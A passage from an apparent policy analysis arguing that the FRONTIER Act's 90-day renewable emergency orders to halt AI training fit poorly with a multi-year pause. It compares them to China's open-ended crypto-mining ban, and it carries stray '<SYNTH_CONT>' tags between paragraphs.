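These rules make sense for a defect that a developer can fix, such as weak protection against theft, but they suit a long pause less well. The AI Futures Project wants a pause because making AI safe may take many years. An official might struggle to show every three months that a model still posed an *imminent* risk while its developer wasn't training it. The bill's test does cover what would happen if the order were lifted, which would help the official, but a risk that might take years to appear would hardly count as imminent.

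The office that advises the Secretary would also be busy licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports and carrying out other duties listed in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It would have 180 days after the bill became law to write its main regulations. If an emergency came in those first months, the office might not yet have staff who could judge the evidence.

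Brookings predicted in 2023 that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, people would disagree over whether to extend it, lift it or replace it with different rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, that argument could return every 90 days, while the halted developer lost money and its competitors kept training.

China's mining ban had no expiry date, so it remained in force even when officials paid little attention to it. Provinces could enforce it slowly, as Sichuan did, and return to it years later, as Xinjiang has done with its raids. But an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse if officials lost interest, missed a deadline or couldn't agree on a new finding, and a developer with a saved checkpoint could legally resume training the same day.
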